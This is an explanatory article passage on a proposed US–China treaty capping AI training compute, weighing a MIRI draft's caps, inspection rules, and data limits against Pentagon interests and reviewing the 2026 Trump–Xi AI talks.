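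Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so people with small undeclared clusters could do little harm. Scher and colleagues include the research ban because better algorithms would otherwise let those clusters train dangerous models within a few years.

The draft sets no ratio between American and Chinese chips, but it caps training runs at one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Horinger could reach that cap in about five hours, so extra chips would give the United States almost no advantage in training. The United States would still have 15 times as much compute as China for running existing models. This is nearly the opposite of the SALT I bargain, so the Pentagon would find the draft very hard to accept. The department's current models would keep working, but it could not expect much better ones.

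Military and intelligence sites would not be exempt, but they could have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and that other countries may think special treatment unfair.

The rules on training data could cause more trouble. If the Pentagon wanted to train a commercial model on its operational data, which Hegseth considers its one irreplaceable advantage, it could use about 17 billion tokens before reaching 10²² operations. This assumes a model that takes 200 billion operations to process a token and roughly three times as many to train on one. The limit would allow as much text as 170,000 novels, but probably not years of drone video. For a larger run, the Pentagon would have to show the data to the technical body and get a Chinese inspector's approval. The draft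 allows exceptions, but Beijing could veto them.

The inspection rules have a weakness too, because China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in each country, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to agree unanimously. An American government that suspected cheating might have to rely on its own intelligence, then choose between accepting the risk and attacking a Chinese data centre.

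One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. Scher and colleagues put few restrictions on existing models because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research very much. They warned that once models could, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training. AI agents now do a growing share of research at the leading companies. A version written today would probably have to limit what the Pentagon and everyone else could run, which would remove the draft's main attraction for defence officials.

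### What safeguards could a president offer?

Kennedy and Clinton won the Joint Chiefs' support for test bans by promising them stronger laboratories and better monitoring. To win similar support for a compute limit, a president could begin with a law that reserves chips for the armed forces and the NSA, with a right to commandeer more in a war. This would take little from other users under a high limit, but it would matter much more if the whole country had only two million H100-equivalents to share.

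The nearest equivalent to Kennedy's underground tests would be a large government programme to get more out of each chip through better algorithms and software. This would let the Pentagon keep competing on quality under any of the four designs, although the MIRI draft would prohibit much of the work.

The chiefs would also want a way to restore US compute quickly. If the United States had to switch off 28 million H100-equivalents, it could seal them in place under joint guard instead of destroying them. If inspectors then found 500,000 undeclared H100-equivalents in China, the treaty could let the United States switch on the same number, or twice as many. This would address one of the biggest objections to parity, which is that the United States would already be behind when it discovered the cheating.

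Beijing would see the same chips as a threat, because Washington could restore its 15-to-1 lead within weeks of leaving the treaty. Both governments might accept a slower release or store some of the chips in another country. Scher and colleagues mention the more drastic possibility of letting each government permanently shut off the other's large clusters. The Pentagon seems unlikely to give China that power over computers that American forces depend on.

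Someone would also have to bear the cost of switching off the chips. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the owners might argue that an order to switch off their chips amounted to taking them. Even at $10,000 each, 28 million H100-equivalents would be worth $280 billion.

Parity would require fewer promises if it were reached gradually. The United States could release chips to China in stages, each conditional on successful inspections, and the agreement could expire after five years unless both sides renewed it. The chiefs would then need much less initial trust in China or in a future president's promises.

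### Where the talks stand

The two governments have not come close to discussing any of this. Xi Jinping pressed for AI safeguards during a state visit to Washington in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). But they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

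The White House has not defined what counts as an incident for its new channel with China, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. The July attack on Hugging Face might or might not qualify. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the summit produced no major breakthrough.

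Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, quickly set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. The MIRI draft, with its international inspectors and technical body, is the kind of arrangement Kratsios opposes. A ratio or training ceiling that the United States and China negotiated and verified between themselves might escape this objection, though Kratsios gave no sign of wanting one.

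BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish basic guardrails for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

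This understanding limits how armed forces use AI without limiting how much compute they have. A commander who approves a list of 1,000 targets in an afternoon is involved, even if an AI chose all of them. The Pentagon could probably comply without changing its plans much.

In the same interview, Bessent insisted that American companies had to keep their technological lead. He called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks, and he saw no conflict between keeping it and the agreement on human involvement. Of the four designs, only a frozen ratio clearly fits his position. An equal training ceiling might fit if it were high enough to leave American models ahead.

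The talks resemble the first stage of the plan that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft. That stage includes a joint declaration by the two leaders on responsible AI, a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and some sharing of information about AI and chips. The new incident channel and the understanding on human involvement are modest steps of this kind. Neither government has promised to tell the other where its chips are. Such a promise would be a much better sign that a compute limit was possible.

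Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Russian state broadcaster RT reports in *Трамп заявил о предстоящем визите Си Цзиньпина на саммит «двадцатки» в Майами* (2026) that Trump has said Xi will attend. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Lawder and Chiacu expect tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be left for the two leaders to settle there, so an agreement on compute would be very surprising.
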